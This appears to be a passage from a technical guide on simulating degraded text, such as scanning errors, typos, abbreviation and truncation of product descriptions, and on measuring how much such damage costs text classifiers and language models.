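The character error rate (CER) puts all these changes on one scale. It uses the Levenshtein distance, written Lev, which is the smallest number of single-character substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into another:

CER = Lev(x, x′) / |x|

Here |x| is the length of the clean text. A scanner might turn the phone-case description into "Samsung ALC82O rnobile phone case Cover Brown". Changing the digit 0 to the letter O is one edit, and changing "m" to "rn" is two, a substitution and an insertion. Three edits in 44 characters give a CER of 6.8%. Leaving the six spaces out of the character count would raise it to 7.9%, so a CER is hard to interpret without knowing how characters were counted.

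CER doesn't measure how readable the text is. Abbreviating "mobile" to "mob." takes three edits and "Brown" to "Brwn" takes one, so the abbreviated description has a CER of 9.1%. Most people would still find it easier to read than the scanned one. The swap in "phnoe" counts as two edits because the standard edit distance has no single operation for swapping letters.

For a whole test set, researchers usually add up the edits in all the texts and divide by the total length, so long texts count more than short ones.

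### Hitting an exact error rate

The simplest way to aim for a CER of 5% is to alter each character with a probability of 5%. But the actual rate will vary a little by chance, and some edits cancel out. If a program inserts a second "o" into "phone" and then deletes the first, it has made two edits but the word is unchanged.

Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, developed an algorithm that avoids both problems. HTR stands for handwritten text recognition, and they wanted to know how accurate it must be before scholars can sort, date and search unpublished Greek papyri. They reduced 63,846 published texts to the letters on the papyrus, without accents or word spaces, and damaged them as follows:

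1. **Set the budget.** For a target rate c and a set of texts with N letters in total, the number of edits is K = c·N, rounded to a whole number. Each text gets a share in proportion to its length.
2. **Choose the positions.** The edits in a text fall on random letters, no two of them adjacent. Gaps where the papyrus is damaged stay as they are.
3. **Choose the edits.** Substitutions, insertions and deletions occur in the ratio 3:1:1. A substitution puts in any different letter, with equal probability. An inserted letter must differ from the letters on both sides of it, and the program never deletes a letter that is the same as its neighbour. These two restrictions remove the commonest ways for edits to cancel.
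4. **Check the distance.** The program computes the Levenshtein distance between the clean and damaged texts. If it is less than the number of edits, the program redraws the line at fault with the same budget.

The last step is rarely needed at low rates. It applied to 0.4% of the test documents at a CER of 5% and to 6% at a CER of 20%. The resulting rate is exact for the whole set, apart from the rounding of K.

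The character error rate (CER) can't match the target exactly in every short text, because edits come in whole numbers. At a target of 5%, a 12-letter fragment gets one edit, which is 8.3%, and an eight-letter fragment gets none. At 1% or 2%, no text under 20 letters changes. A 44-character product description would need 0.44 of an edit to reach 1%, so it ends up either unchanged or at 2.3%. A low average CER across a catalogue therefore means a few damaged entries among many clean ones.

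### Scattered errors, bursts and uneven lines

Repushko and Chepel also arranged the same number of edits in other patterns. The burst variant groups the substitutions into runs of two to four neighbouring letters, as when a recogniser misreads a damaged word. The uneven-line variant gives each line a random weight, drawn from a log-normal distribution with σ = 0.5, so a line one standard deviation above the median gets about 1.6 times as many errors as the median line. Two other variants change the mix of edits.

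The arrangement made a large difference. The table gives the macro F1 of a simple classifier that sorts papyri into four types, such as letters and lists, by counting sequences of one to five characters. It was trained on clean text, where it scored 0.909.

| Pattern at a CER of 20% | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Bursts | 0.828 |
| Equal numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions | 0.735 |
| Uneven lines | 0.691 |
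| Scattered, 3:1:1 | 0.678 |
| Scattered, substitutions only | 0.587 |

Letter sequences explain most of this ranking. If errors fall independently at a rate c, a sequence of n letters survives with probability (1 − c)^n, the same formula as for keeping n needed words under random deletion. At a CER of 20%, about half of the three-letter sequences survive and a third of the five-letter ones. Errors in a burst damage many of the same sequences, so more of the text stays intact. The mix of error types also matters, because a substitution breaks every sequence that contains the letter, while an insertion breaks only the sequences it falls inside. Replacing the "o" in "phone" destroys "pho", "hon" and "one", but inserting a letter before the "o" spares "one".

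Repushko and Chepel compared their noise with a recogniser's output and found that real recognition errors cluster even more than these bursts. Simulating scanning with evenly scattered errors is therefore likely to make the test too harsh. The error rate can't vary between lines in a one-line product description, but a researcher can give each record its own error rate, since some invoices scan cleanly and others barely scan at all.

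### An error rate that falls with word length

Hassan and colleagues chose a different rule for medical abstracts. The probability of an error in a word t with |t| letters is

P(error | t) = 0.15 · |t|^(−0.5)

The error probability is 0.15 divided by the square root of the word's length. It is 0.15 / 2, or 7.5%, for a four-letter word and 0.15 / 3, or 5%, for a nine-letter word. An error is a substitution half of the time, a deletion a quarter of the time, and an insertion a quarter of the time.

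If every letter instead has the same chance of being wrong, long words contain more errors on average than short ones. The table compares the two rules, using an error rate of 1% per letter for the second.

| Word length | Hassan's rule | 1% per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 letters | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 9 letters | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| 18 letters | 3.5% | 16.5% |

The choice probably affects the result, because the words that distinguish one medical topic from another are often long. "Hydroxychloroquine" has 18 letters, and Hassan's rule damages it less than half as often as "dose". A scanner that misreads single characters would damage the longer word more often. The rule is also mild. One edit in 7.5% of four-letter words is a CER of only 1.9%, and the rate for longer words is lower still. The small drop in macro F1, from 0.7732 to 0.7654 on 10,000 abstracts, is therefore unsurprising. Hassan and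 colleagues wanted a repeatable stress test for a spelling corrector, and they don't claim to reproduce real software errors.

### Why one wrong letter can matter so much

A classifier that works with whole words can't match "phpne" to "phone". Language models partly avoid this problem by splitting unfamiliar words into smaller tokens. The tokenizer, which does the splitting, has a fixed vocabulary in which common words usually have their own token. One typo can turn a familiar token into several fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data.

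*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). When a spacing error runs the words together, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits them into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", where "ns" joins the end of one word to the start of the next. A tokenizer built from web pages may keep a common misspelling such as "teh" as a single token, because people type it so often. Random typos are mostly rarer than real ones, so they may break up words more.

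Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in clean and altered forms. With noise such as typos, scanning errors and missing spaces, the models lost an average of 15% of their clean accuracy in English and 21% in the other four languages.

Fragmentation doesn't seem to explain all of the loss. One of the 14 models uses the ByT5 tokenizer, which reads text as single bytes and so has no word tokens to break. This model lost much less than average on English spelling and grammar mistakes (4% against 11%), but only slightly less on English noise (14% against 15%). The most robust model overall used an English-only vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a method that tends to split the same word in the same way each time, so consistent splitting may matter as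 much as small units. This is uncertain because the tokenizers differ in several ways at once.

A second approach dispenses with tokens altogether. PIXEL is a language model that receives text as an image, cut into small patches. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared it with BERT on film reviews (SST-2) and on pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other (MNLI). They trained both models on 24,000 clean examples for each task and added typos with MulTypo only at the test stage. These are the results at the highest typo rate, 40%:

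| | BERT, SST-2 | PIXEL, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | PIXEL, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in input length | +29.8% | about −1% | +29.1% | about −1% |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 20.4% | 3.5% | 23.7% | 7.2% |

BERT's input grows because words are split into more tokens. This growth can itself cause problems in long documents, since a 400-token text would grow to about 520 tokens and exceed a 512-token limit. The number of patches in PIXEL's input barely changes, and a misspelled word still looks much like the correct one.

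These percentages somewhat overstate PIXEL's advantage, because it starts from a lower score. In a separate comparison on clean film reviews, it scored 85.9% and BERT 92.3%. PIXEL was also harder to train, and some of its training runs failed completely. The two models differ in how they were pretrained as well as in how they process text, so Tang and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to tokens. Still, the difference between losses of 20.4% and 3.5% is too large for the lower starting point to explain.

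### How many errors are realistic?

Ryu and colleagues consider p = 0.3 the setting closest to real user text, based on a 2014 study by Lyddy and colleagues in which roughly a quarter of the words in university students' text messages departed from standard spelling. The study is useful evidence for informal spelling but weak evidence for typos at the same rate, because forms like "u" are deliberate. Ryu and colleagues also cite a finding that about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a standard vocabulary, compared with 17% in edited English. On that evidence, careless or informal writing accounts for only about eight percentage points of the Twitter figure.

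Abbreviations and errors in text messages may also differ from those in invoices. A researcher with unlabelled product records can get a fair estimate of how common they are by measuring the share of words in the records that don't appear in the clean catalogue, then subtracting the share of such words in catalogue entries held back for comparison. The subtraction corrects for codes like "ALC820", which will be missing in both cases.

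Rates per word and rates per character are easy to confuse. If each letter independently has a probability c of being wrong, a word of L letters contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − c)^L. For a five-letter word, this is 23% at a CER of 5% and 67% at a CER of 20%. By contrast, if a text consists of five-letter words and a fifth of them contain one edit each, the CER is only 4%. A report of "20% noise" could therefore mean that a fifth of the words contain errors or that most of them do.

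The same setting can also change different amounts of text depending on the operator. At p = 0.3, Ryu's punctuation operator changed 16% of tokens, while the typo and informal-spelling operators each changed between 25% and 29%. Reporting the share of words or characters that changed is therefore safer than reporting the setting.

People need to check whether heavily damaged text still makes sense. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used MulTypo at three settings on 45 test questions and instructions for language models. Two raters judged whether each damaged version kept both its meaning and the details needed to answer it, and a third settled disagreements. Even at the lightest setting, 0.1, only 88.3% of the versions passed, and this fell to 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. The sample was small and the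 raters belonged to the research team. Still, at the heaviest setting, a model might fail on a third of the texts because the damage had changed their meaning or removed details it needed.

### Which corruption comes first

Real records often have several faults, and the order in which a program adds them changes the result. Ryu and colleagues explain that abbreviation should come before typos because a dictionary lookup fails on misspelled words. If a typo has turned "mobile" into "mobiel", the program won't find the entry that shortens it to "mob."

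Truncation usually belongs after abbreviation, because senders shorten words to fit the field. In a 30-character field, abbreviating "mobile" before cutting gives "Samsung ALC820 mob. phone case", which fits exactly and names the right product. Cutting first gives "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone ca", and abbreviating "mobile" afterwards can't restore the lost letters. If someone prints and scans the record, scanning errors come last, since they can affect anything on the page, including the typos.

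### Whether the damage adds up

Testing each corruption separately doesn't show what they do together. Liu and colleagues measured this with four versions of every question: clean, with typos, rewritten in a simulated second-language style, and rewritten with typos added afterwards. The rewriting followed rules such as leaving out articles and changing the word order, with eight settings modelled on different first languages. They defined an interaction score:

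δ = (Δ_style + Δ_typo) − Δ_both

Each Δ is the drop from the clean score. If δ is zero, the combined drop equals the sum of the two separate drops. A positive δ means the combination did less damage than that sum, and a negative δ means it did more.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the Arabic-based style and the heaviest typos.

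| Model | Clean | Typos | Style | Both | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 64.6 | −1.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9 | 58.1 | 54.5 | 37.2 | +1.5 |

Averaged over all models and settings, δ on these problems was close to zero, whereas independent damage would have given a different value. GPT-5.2 kept 94.0% of its clean score with typos and 74.1% with the style change. If the two acted independently, it should have kept 94.0% of 74.1% with both, for an accuracy of 67.4%. Its actual accuracy was 64.6%, a shortfall of 2.8 points. For LLaMA-3-8B the shortfall was 4.0 points.

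The pattern differed on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3-8B had a δ of about 11 points, meaning that the combination did much less harm than the sum of the separate effects. This may be partly because guessing among four options gets a quarter of them right, which limits how far scores can fall. The raters also found that the style rewriting alone kept the necessary content in only 60% to 73% of cases, depending on the setting, so some of the fall in all these scores comes from questions that no longer made sense.

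When corruptions overlap, their combined damage can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Ryu and colleagues applied informal spelling, typos and missing punctuation in turn, each at p = 0.3. The shares of tokens that each changed alone add up to 69%, but together they changed only 47%, because later operators often hit words that earlier ones had already altered. The study had language models judge whether a passage favoured one of two people. The separate corruptions changed 4.3%, 10.6% and 10.7% of Llama 3.1's decisions, which sum to 25.6%, but the combination changed only 12.3%.

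The designer of a simulation also has to choose how often faults occur together in the same record. As with blank fields, drawing each fault independently produces too few records with several faults if the same hurried senders cause them all.

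## Having a language model write the degraded text

A language model can degrade text from a written description of the damage and may supply abbreviations that no dictionary lists, whereas a coded operator can produce only the damage its author thought of. But the model's output is harder to predict, so it needs more checking. Gholamian and colleagues used this method in 2024 with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but their study is still useful because the paper prints both prompts in full and most of the difficulties came from the prompts and the checks.

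### The two prompts

Both prompts begin by telling GPT-4 that it has a new job classifying products for the Icecat catalogue. They then give it a description and the name of a category the product belongs to.

The abbreviation prompt instructs GPT-4 to replace words with short forms, as might happen in shipment details. The model must keep the words in order, abbreviate no more than 20% of them, and avoid any change that could alter the product's classification.

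The amputation prompt calls for a much shorter description, without technical characteristics or anything else that isn't needed to identify the product. GPT-4 has to follow three steps:

1. Leave a description of fewer than five words unchanged.
2. In a longer one, select the five most important words.
3. Put those words in their original order.

For the combined version, Gholamian and colleagues amputated each description and then abbreviated what was left. This order keeps the damage mild, because abbreviating 20% of five words changes only one word. If abbreviation came first, a 15-word description could have three words abbreviated, and all three could be among the five kept.

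The paper gives these results for the phone case:

| Version | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown | None |
| Abbreviated | samsung alc820 mob. phone case cover brwn | 2 of 7 words shortened |
| Amputated | samsung alc820 mobile phone case | 2 of 7 words dropped |
| Combined | samsung alc820 mob. phone case | 2 words dropped, 1 of the other 5 shortened |

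The abbreviated version breaks the prompt's limit, since two words out of seven is 29%. All three damaged versions have also lost their capitals, which neither prompt mentions. If this happened throughout the test set, the missing capitals were a third kind of damage for any case-sensitive classifier, and their effect on its scores would be wrongly attributed to abbreviation or amputation.

### How the prompts differ from the definitions

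The paper's definition requires words to be selected at random, and selecting them by importance instead makes a large difference for the phone case. Of the 21 ways to keep five of the phone case's seven words, 14 keep "phone" together with "case" or "Cover". Random removal would therefore leave the product identifiable 67% of the time, whereas the prompt is meant to keep it identifiable every time.

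Naming the product's category in the prompt may help GPT-4 keep the words the classifier needs. The template's slot for the category is labelled "industry_input", and the paper doesn't explain which level of Icecat's hierarchy went into it. "Computers & Electronics" would reveal nothing, because every product in the dataset belongs there. "Mobile Phone Cases" would give GPT-4 the correct class before it chose which words to keep. Some knowledge of the product is realistic, since a real clerk knows what is in the box, but the clerk doesn't know the classifier's classes and has no reason to preserve the evidence for one of them.

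The prompts also give GPT-4 the role of a classifier, although the person who damages a description is usually a sender in a hurry. Gholamian and colleagues wanted a person to still be able to classify the damaged descriptions. This requirement helps preserve the labels, but it excludes the worst real records, such as the "not available" entries that French Customs complained about. The results therefore apply to damaged descriptions that a person can still classify.

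GPT-4 was also one of the classifiers in the study, and it was the most robust. It can presumably interpret the abbreviations it writes, and the five words it picks as most important may be the ones it would use to classify the product. This could exaggerate its lead over a conventionally trained classifier, but it probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Llama 2, a model from another company, also lost less of its score than the trained classifier when it was given similar examples. Having a second, unrelated model write another version of the damaged text would show how much the results depend on which model writes it.

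### What the checks prove

Gholamian and colleagues checked the damaged text from Icecat and from WDC-222, a harder test set of 2,984 product descriptions from varied sources. For the human checks, they drew 100 descriptions at random from each dataset.

| Check | Icecat | WDC-222 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to clean text, abbreviated | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| Similarity to clean text, amputated | 0.909 | 0.907 |
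| Similarity to clean text, combined | 0.848 | 0.843 |
| Abbreviations that annotators expanded correctly | 80% | 85% |
| Annotators' accuracy, clean text | 76% | 72% |
| Annotators' accuracy, combined damage | 72% | 67% |
| Annotators' accuracy, combined damage with similar examples | 97% | 95% |

The similarity scores come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A score of 0.848 doesn't mean that 84.8% of the meaning survived. Interpreting it requires the typical score for two different products, such as a phone and a phone case, which the paper doesn't give. "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone" names the wrong product but might still score well because it shares most of its words with the clean description.

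The scores also don't measure realism, because they compare the damaged text with the clean text. An operator that changed nothing would score 1.

The same problem affects the check on length. Gholamian and colleagues compared the lengths of the clean and damaged descriptions, in tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of texts with length i in the two sets, and the divergence is 0 when these shares match. It was 0.2 or less for every version, which they consider small. They use this to argue that slight changes in the text can cause a large loss of accuracy, and comparing with clean text is reasonable for that purpose. But if real shipment descriptions are far shorter than catalogue entries, a realistic simulation should show a large divergence.

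The low figure is also a little surprising. If half of a catalogue's entries had five words and half had ten, cutting them all to five would give a divergence of the damaged set from the clean one of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The real Icecat and WDC-222 entries may mostly have been short already, or GPT-4 may often have kept more than five words. Counting tokens would also hide some of the change, since a code like "ALC820" can count as several tokens.

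The annotators' success in expanding abbreviations shows that most of the short forms were readable, but not that senders use them. Failure to expand an abbreviation doesn't necessarily matter to a classifier, because someone who can't work out "brwn" may still recognise that the text describes a phone case.

The paper gives the least detail about its most direct evidence of realism. Experts who knew Thomson Reuters' trade data helped design the degradation, and a manual review found the results plausible, but the paper gives no figures for the review. A blind test, in which reviewers tried to tell real descriptions from generated ones, would have been stronger evidence. A score near 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The company could have published that score without releasing any confidential records.

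### Why people did better on damaged text than on clean text

Annotators correctly classified 76% of the clean Icecat descriptions and 97% of the damaged ones when they had similar examples to look at. They did better on the damaged descriptions because their task was easier, not because damage made the products easier to recognise.

For the 76% and 72% figures, annotators had to choose from Icecat's 370 classes. For the 97% figure, software first found the five clean descriptions most similar to the damaged one. The annotator picked the closest match, and Gholamian and colleagues checked whether its label was correct. The annotator therefore had at most five classes to choose from, and if all five descriptions belonged to the correct class, any choice was right. Catalogues often list one product in several colours, so one of the five might describe the same product in another colour.

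The 97% figure gives some support to the paper's conclusion that the meaning mostly survived. An annotator can be right only if at least one of the five examples has the correct class, so the search software must have found such an example for at least 97 of the 100 damaged descriptions. The damaged text therefore still resembled descriptions of other products in its class. However, much of the annotation accuracy is due to the search software.

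The study did not test annotators on clean descriptions with five similar examples. If they had scored 98% on that test, the damage would have lowered their score by about one point. Without that test, the only fair comparisons are 76% with 72% and 72% with 67%. With 100 descriptions in each set, chance could produce differences of four or five points. Counting how many answers changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, would have given a more precise result.

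Annotators also misclassified about a quarter of the products when the descriptions were clean, and the trained classifier was much more accurate than that on Icecat. Annotator accuracy therefore isn't an upper limit on classifier accuracy, and annotators' errors on damaged text don't show that the right class was unrecoverable.

### Training a model on real errors

A developer can also train a language model on real errors instead of describing them in writing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* with TableEG, a version of the open model LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. TableEG puts errors into table cells to test software that finds and repairs them. It wasn't built for text classifiers, but it might also work for those that classify table rows, such as product records with fields for brand, colour and material.

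Liu and colleagues objected to the errors that BART, an older rule-based program, produces. BART might change the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" or a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". TableEG might instead substitute the title of another real film or change the running time to "521 min".

TableEG was trained on 12 real datasets from 10 fields, including flights, beers and company records. The share of wrong cells ranged from 0.01% in a set of sensor readings to 34% in the company records. Each training example contained an instruction, a few rows of a table and the expected output. For generating errors, the rows were clean and the output specified which cell to change, the type of error and the wrong value. Other examples trained the model to find and correct errors. The training also included simple exercises such as swapping columns, because language models often lose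 track of rows and columns.

The user sets the share of cells to damage and the mix of error types. An ordinary program then controls the process:

1. Calculate the number of errors. For 1,000 records with five fields and a rate of 10%, this is 500.
2. Take a random sample of rows and have TableEG introduce one error of the required type.
3. Accept the error if the value really changed and the cell hasn't been used before. Otherwise discard it.
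4. Repeat until the number of accepted errors reaches the target.

TableEG determines what each error looks like and the program counts the errors, so the model can't exceed the limit the way GPT-4 did with the phone case.

Liu and colleagues compared TableEG with BART and with GPT-3.5, which had no extra training. Pattern similarity represents each error as a vector from the correct value to the wrong one. For each generated error, it takes the 20 real errors with the most similar correct values and records how closely the best match points in the same direction. Column overlap compares each column's share of the real errors with its share of the generated errors, dividing the smaller share by the larger and averaging the results over all columns. Type divergence measures how far the mix of error types in the generated errors differs from the mix in the real ones, so lower is better. All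 figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | TableEG | BART | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern similarity, average of four datasets | 77.8 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Column overlap, flights | 82.3 | 34.7 | 44.7 |
| Column overlap, beers | 40.4 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| Type divergence, flights | 8.0 | 42.0 | 20.4 |
| Type divergence, beers | 28.8 | 55.9 | 60.8 |

The pattern scores probably favour TableEG, because the lists of numbers come from its own internal layers, which were trained on real errors. An unrelated embedding model would have been fairer. The column and type results cover only datasets TableEG had trained on, and the user can set the mix of types in advance. Even so, the gaps in column overlap are large. TableEG also led in pattern similarity on two datasets it hadn't seen, though by a smaller margin.

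GPT-3.5 did no better than hand-written rules overall, beating BART on flights but doing worse on beers. It is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors are realistic because a language model wrote them.

A further test compared how well error-detection programs coped with real and generated errors. These are the F1 scores of Raha, the best of the three programs:

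| Dataset | Generated errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Films | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Companies | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Marketing | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Liu and colleagues overstate the similarity when they conclude that the results match closely on nearly all the datasets. The generated errors were easier for Raha to detect than the real ones on three of the four datasets, and much easier on the marketing data. Another program, Horizon, detected 83% of the generated errors in the company data but only 36% of the real ones. TableEG was trained on data from all four sources, so the errors it generates for a new kind of table could be less realistic.

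Product descriptions would need a different training set of pairs, each containing the text the sender typed and a corrected version. A company whose staff already correct descriptions may have thousands of these pairs. Most researchers have none, and creating them would take much the same labelling work that simulation was supposed to avoid.

### Prompts against coded operators

Prompting a language model is attractive when researchers know little about how the real text is degraded. A current model can abbreviate a trade term that isn't in any dictionary, and can use the rest of the description to avoid a confusing short form. But it has no information about how often one company's senders write "brwn" unless someone supplies their records. A researcher who has those records can also build a dictionary with the correct frequencies, which removes much of the model's advantage.

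Code gives better control over severity. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), which tests whether language models used as judges get worse as their input does, sets the chance of damaging each token with

p(α) = α · p_max

α runs from 0 to 1. If p_max is 0.4, an α of 0.5 damages about 20% of tokens and an α of 1 damages about 40%. A prompt that allows "at most 20%" sets only an upper limit, so a model could satisfy it without changing anything. Raising the limit to 40% might double the damage or barely affect it.

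Coded rules are also easier to repeat. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reapplied word-removal rules published in 2022, such as deleting every noun or keeping only the nouns and verbs. These rules rely on software that labels each word's part of speech, and a different version might label some words differently, but anyone can keep a copy of the old version.

Nobody outside OpenAI can keep a copy of GPT-4. *Deprecation notice* (2026), posted on the company's developer forum, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, the version that wrote the damaged descriptions. OpenAI no longer lists it among upcoming retirements, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule. Anyone who runs the same prompts today has to use another model and will get different text. Publishing the damaged descriptions allows later comparisons on the same products, but doesn't help anyone who wants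 to damage new descriptions. A model with downloadable weights would serve both purposes. It is also the safer choice for TableEG-style training, because on January 6, 2027 OpenAI will stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs.

Code is cheaper than a language model for large test sets. Producing three damaged versions of 5,000 Icecat descriptions and all of WDC-222 takes about 24,000 requests to a model. Gholamian and colleagues used only 5,000 of Icecat's 153,095 test entries to limit what they spent on language models, whereas a simple operator could damage the full set in minutes on a laptop. Prompts are quicker to set up, though, because writing one takes an hour, while compiling a good dictionary of trade abbreviations can take weeks.

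The two methods work well together. A program can choose which words to shorten, at random and at a known rate, and a model can then supply a short form for each. If the program selected positions 3 and 7, the model would receive the phone-case description and return short forms for "mobile" and "Brown". The prompt wouldn't need to include the category. Saving the short forms would build a dictionary that later runs could use instead of the model.

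### Automatic checks on generated text

A short program can catch many faults before the damaged text reaches a classifier. The examples below are invented.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The output contains only the description | "Here is the shortened version: samsung mob. phone case" |
| Every word matches a clean word or could be its short form, in the same order | "samsung phone cover mobile" |
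| Words containing digits are either intact or absent | "alc82" for "ALC820" |
| The number of changes is within the limit | Two short forms in seven words, under a 20% limit |
| Capitals change only if the instructions call for it | "samsung" for "Samsung" |
| No two classes share the same damaged text | "samsung brwn" for both a phone and a case |

The program can check for a possible short form by removing any full stop, then confirming that the first letters match and that the remaining letters appear in the same order in the full word. "Brwn" passes as a short form of "Brown", and "hdw" passes as a short form of "hardware". Some genuine abbreviations fail, such as "NY" for "New York", because two words have become one. The program should send failures to a person instead of deleting them, because deletion would remove the more unusual abbreviations and make the classifier test easier.

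Other faults show up only across the whole set. The program should count the descriptions that the model returned unchanged, because a model that edits conservatively may leave many of them alone. It should also compare the lengths and abbreviations with those in real, unlabelled records, because a model may always abbreviate a word the same way.

To test whether the category name affects which words the model keeps, the researcher can run the amputation prompt on a few hundred descriptions with the category and again without it. Suppose "case" or "cover" remains in 98% of phone-case descriptions in the first run and 85% in the second. A model's output can vary even when the prompt doesn't, so the researcher needs a third run, again with the category, to see how much of the 13-point difference could be ordinary variation. If the third run also gives about 98%, the category name is making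 the model keep words that identify the category, and the researcher should leave it out of the prompt.

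## Measuring what degradation costs a classifier

Researchers can score a classifier on clean and degraded text, but how they compare the two scores can change which of two classifiers looks more robust. A score may fall because the damage removed the information that identifies the class, or because the classifier failed to use the information that was left.

### Drop, relative drop and retention

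Write M for any score, such as accuracy or F1. The simplest comparison is the drop, M(clean) − M(degraded). Gholamian and colleagues take its size and divide by the clean score:

Δ = |M(clean) − M(degraded)| / M(clean)

This is the relative drop, and they treat a smaller value as a sign of a more robust classifier. Retention is the share of the clean score that remains:

R = M(degraded) / M(clean)

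If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the drop is 10 percentage points, the relative drop is 11.1% and retention is 88.9%. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of programs that find objects in images, calls retention "relative robustness".

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for dividing by the clean score. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 60% to 55%, both lose 5 points, but the relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%, so the weaker model loses a larger share of its accuracy. The relative increase in errors ranks the models the other way. The first model's errors rise by a quarter, from 20 to 25 per hundred, and the second's by an eighth, from 40 to 45. For an office that has to correct every mistake, the extra work is the same in both cases. No single ratio suits every purpose, so a study should also report the raw clean and degraded scores.

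### When damage raises the score

Relative drop can count an improvement as a loss because its formula takes the absolute value of the change. Gholamian and colleagues asked Llama 2 to pick a product's class from the full list, without showing it any examples. Its weighted F1 on Icecat was 36.9 on clean descriptions and 42.0 on descriptions that GPT-4 had both amputated and abbreviated. The formula reports this gain of 5.1 points as a drop of 13.8%. When the prompt included examples, the same model's F1 fell from 95.9 to 89.6, a relative drop of 6.6%. The measure therefore makes the model look about twice as fragile without examples, even though its score improved. Removing the absolute value corrects this, giving a drop of −13.8% and a retention of 113.8% for the prompt without examples.

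Llama 2's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 40.9%, but its macro F1 fell from 19.9 to 13.1, so it improved on common classes and did worse on rare ones.

Ordinary damage can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answered a calculus question wrongly, but correctly when the question was in capitals. They calculate the change for each question separately, which exposes two more faults in a signed relative drop. It is undefined when the clean score is zero, and it gives rises and falls of the same size different weights. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so a few large rises can dominate an average.

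Their alternative is Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions p and q:

h = 2 arcsin(√q) − 2 arcsin(√p)

Divided by π, it runs from −1 to 1. Moving from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, and moving back gives +0.5.

Averaging the size of each change, ignoring its sign, reveals changes that cancel out in a signed average. On a set of factual questions, the accuracy of the model Mixtral fell from 39% to 36%. The average signed change was −0.04, but the average size was 0.16, so many individual answers had changed in one direction or the other. A business that sends the same product to customs twice, with slightly different wording, may care more about those reversals than about the 3-point drop in accuracy.

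### When a weak model looks robust

A classifier that labels every product "phone case" has perfect retention, because damage can't change its answers. Retention can also favor the weaker of two real classifiers. Without examples, GPT-4's weighted F1 on Icecat fell from 90.8 to 90.2, a relative drop of 0.7%. With examples, it fell from 98.6 to 96.2, a relative drop of 2.4%. The version without examples appears more robust, but the version with examples scored 6 points higher on the damaged text.

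Cohen's h doesn't fix this. For GPT-4's accuracy, it gives a change of about 0.02 without examples and 0.16 with them. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be robust and still perform badly, as Flan-T5-XXL did. It answered 13% of the factual questions correctly both before and after the changes, while Llama 3's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%.

Part of the problem is that guessing still works on damaged text. Subtracting g, the score a classifier would get by guessing, gives an adjusted retention:

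R_adj = (M(degraded) − g) / (M(clean) − g)

On a balanced two-class task, g is 0.5. If a classifier's score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, its retention is 78% but its adjusted retention is 50%, because it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. The adjustment matters most when there are few classes, because guessing then scores higher. *Noise-Response Calibration* suggests this as a reason why GPT-5-mini lost least on two-class film reviews and most on five-class business reviews.

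The same study treats insensitivity to damage as a warning sign. It fits a straight line to the scores at increasing severity, with five runs at each level, and checks whether the slope is significantly below zero. The slope was negative on all four text datasets. With random noise added to tables of numbers, scores declined significantly in only 49 of 138 classification tasks, and the model tended to do worse on clean data in the other tasks than in those 49. A flat line may therefore mean that the model wasn't making much use of the input.

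### The severity curve

A single damaged test set shows a classifier's score at only one level of damage. Testing at several levels gives a severity curve, which a threshold can summarise. A common-sense choice is the highest tested severity at which the classifier keeps at least 90% of its score on clean text, provided that it also does so at every milder level tested. This condition prevents a lucky result at high severity from hiding a failure at a lower one.

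Here are invented accuracies for two classifiers:

| Share of words removed | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

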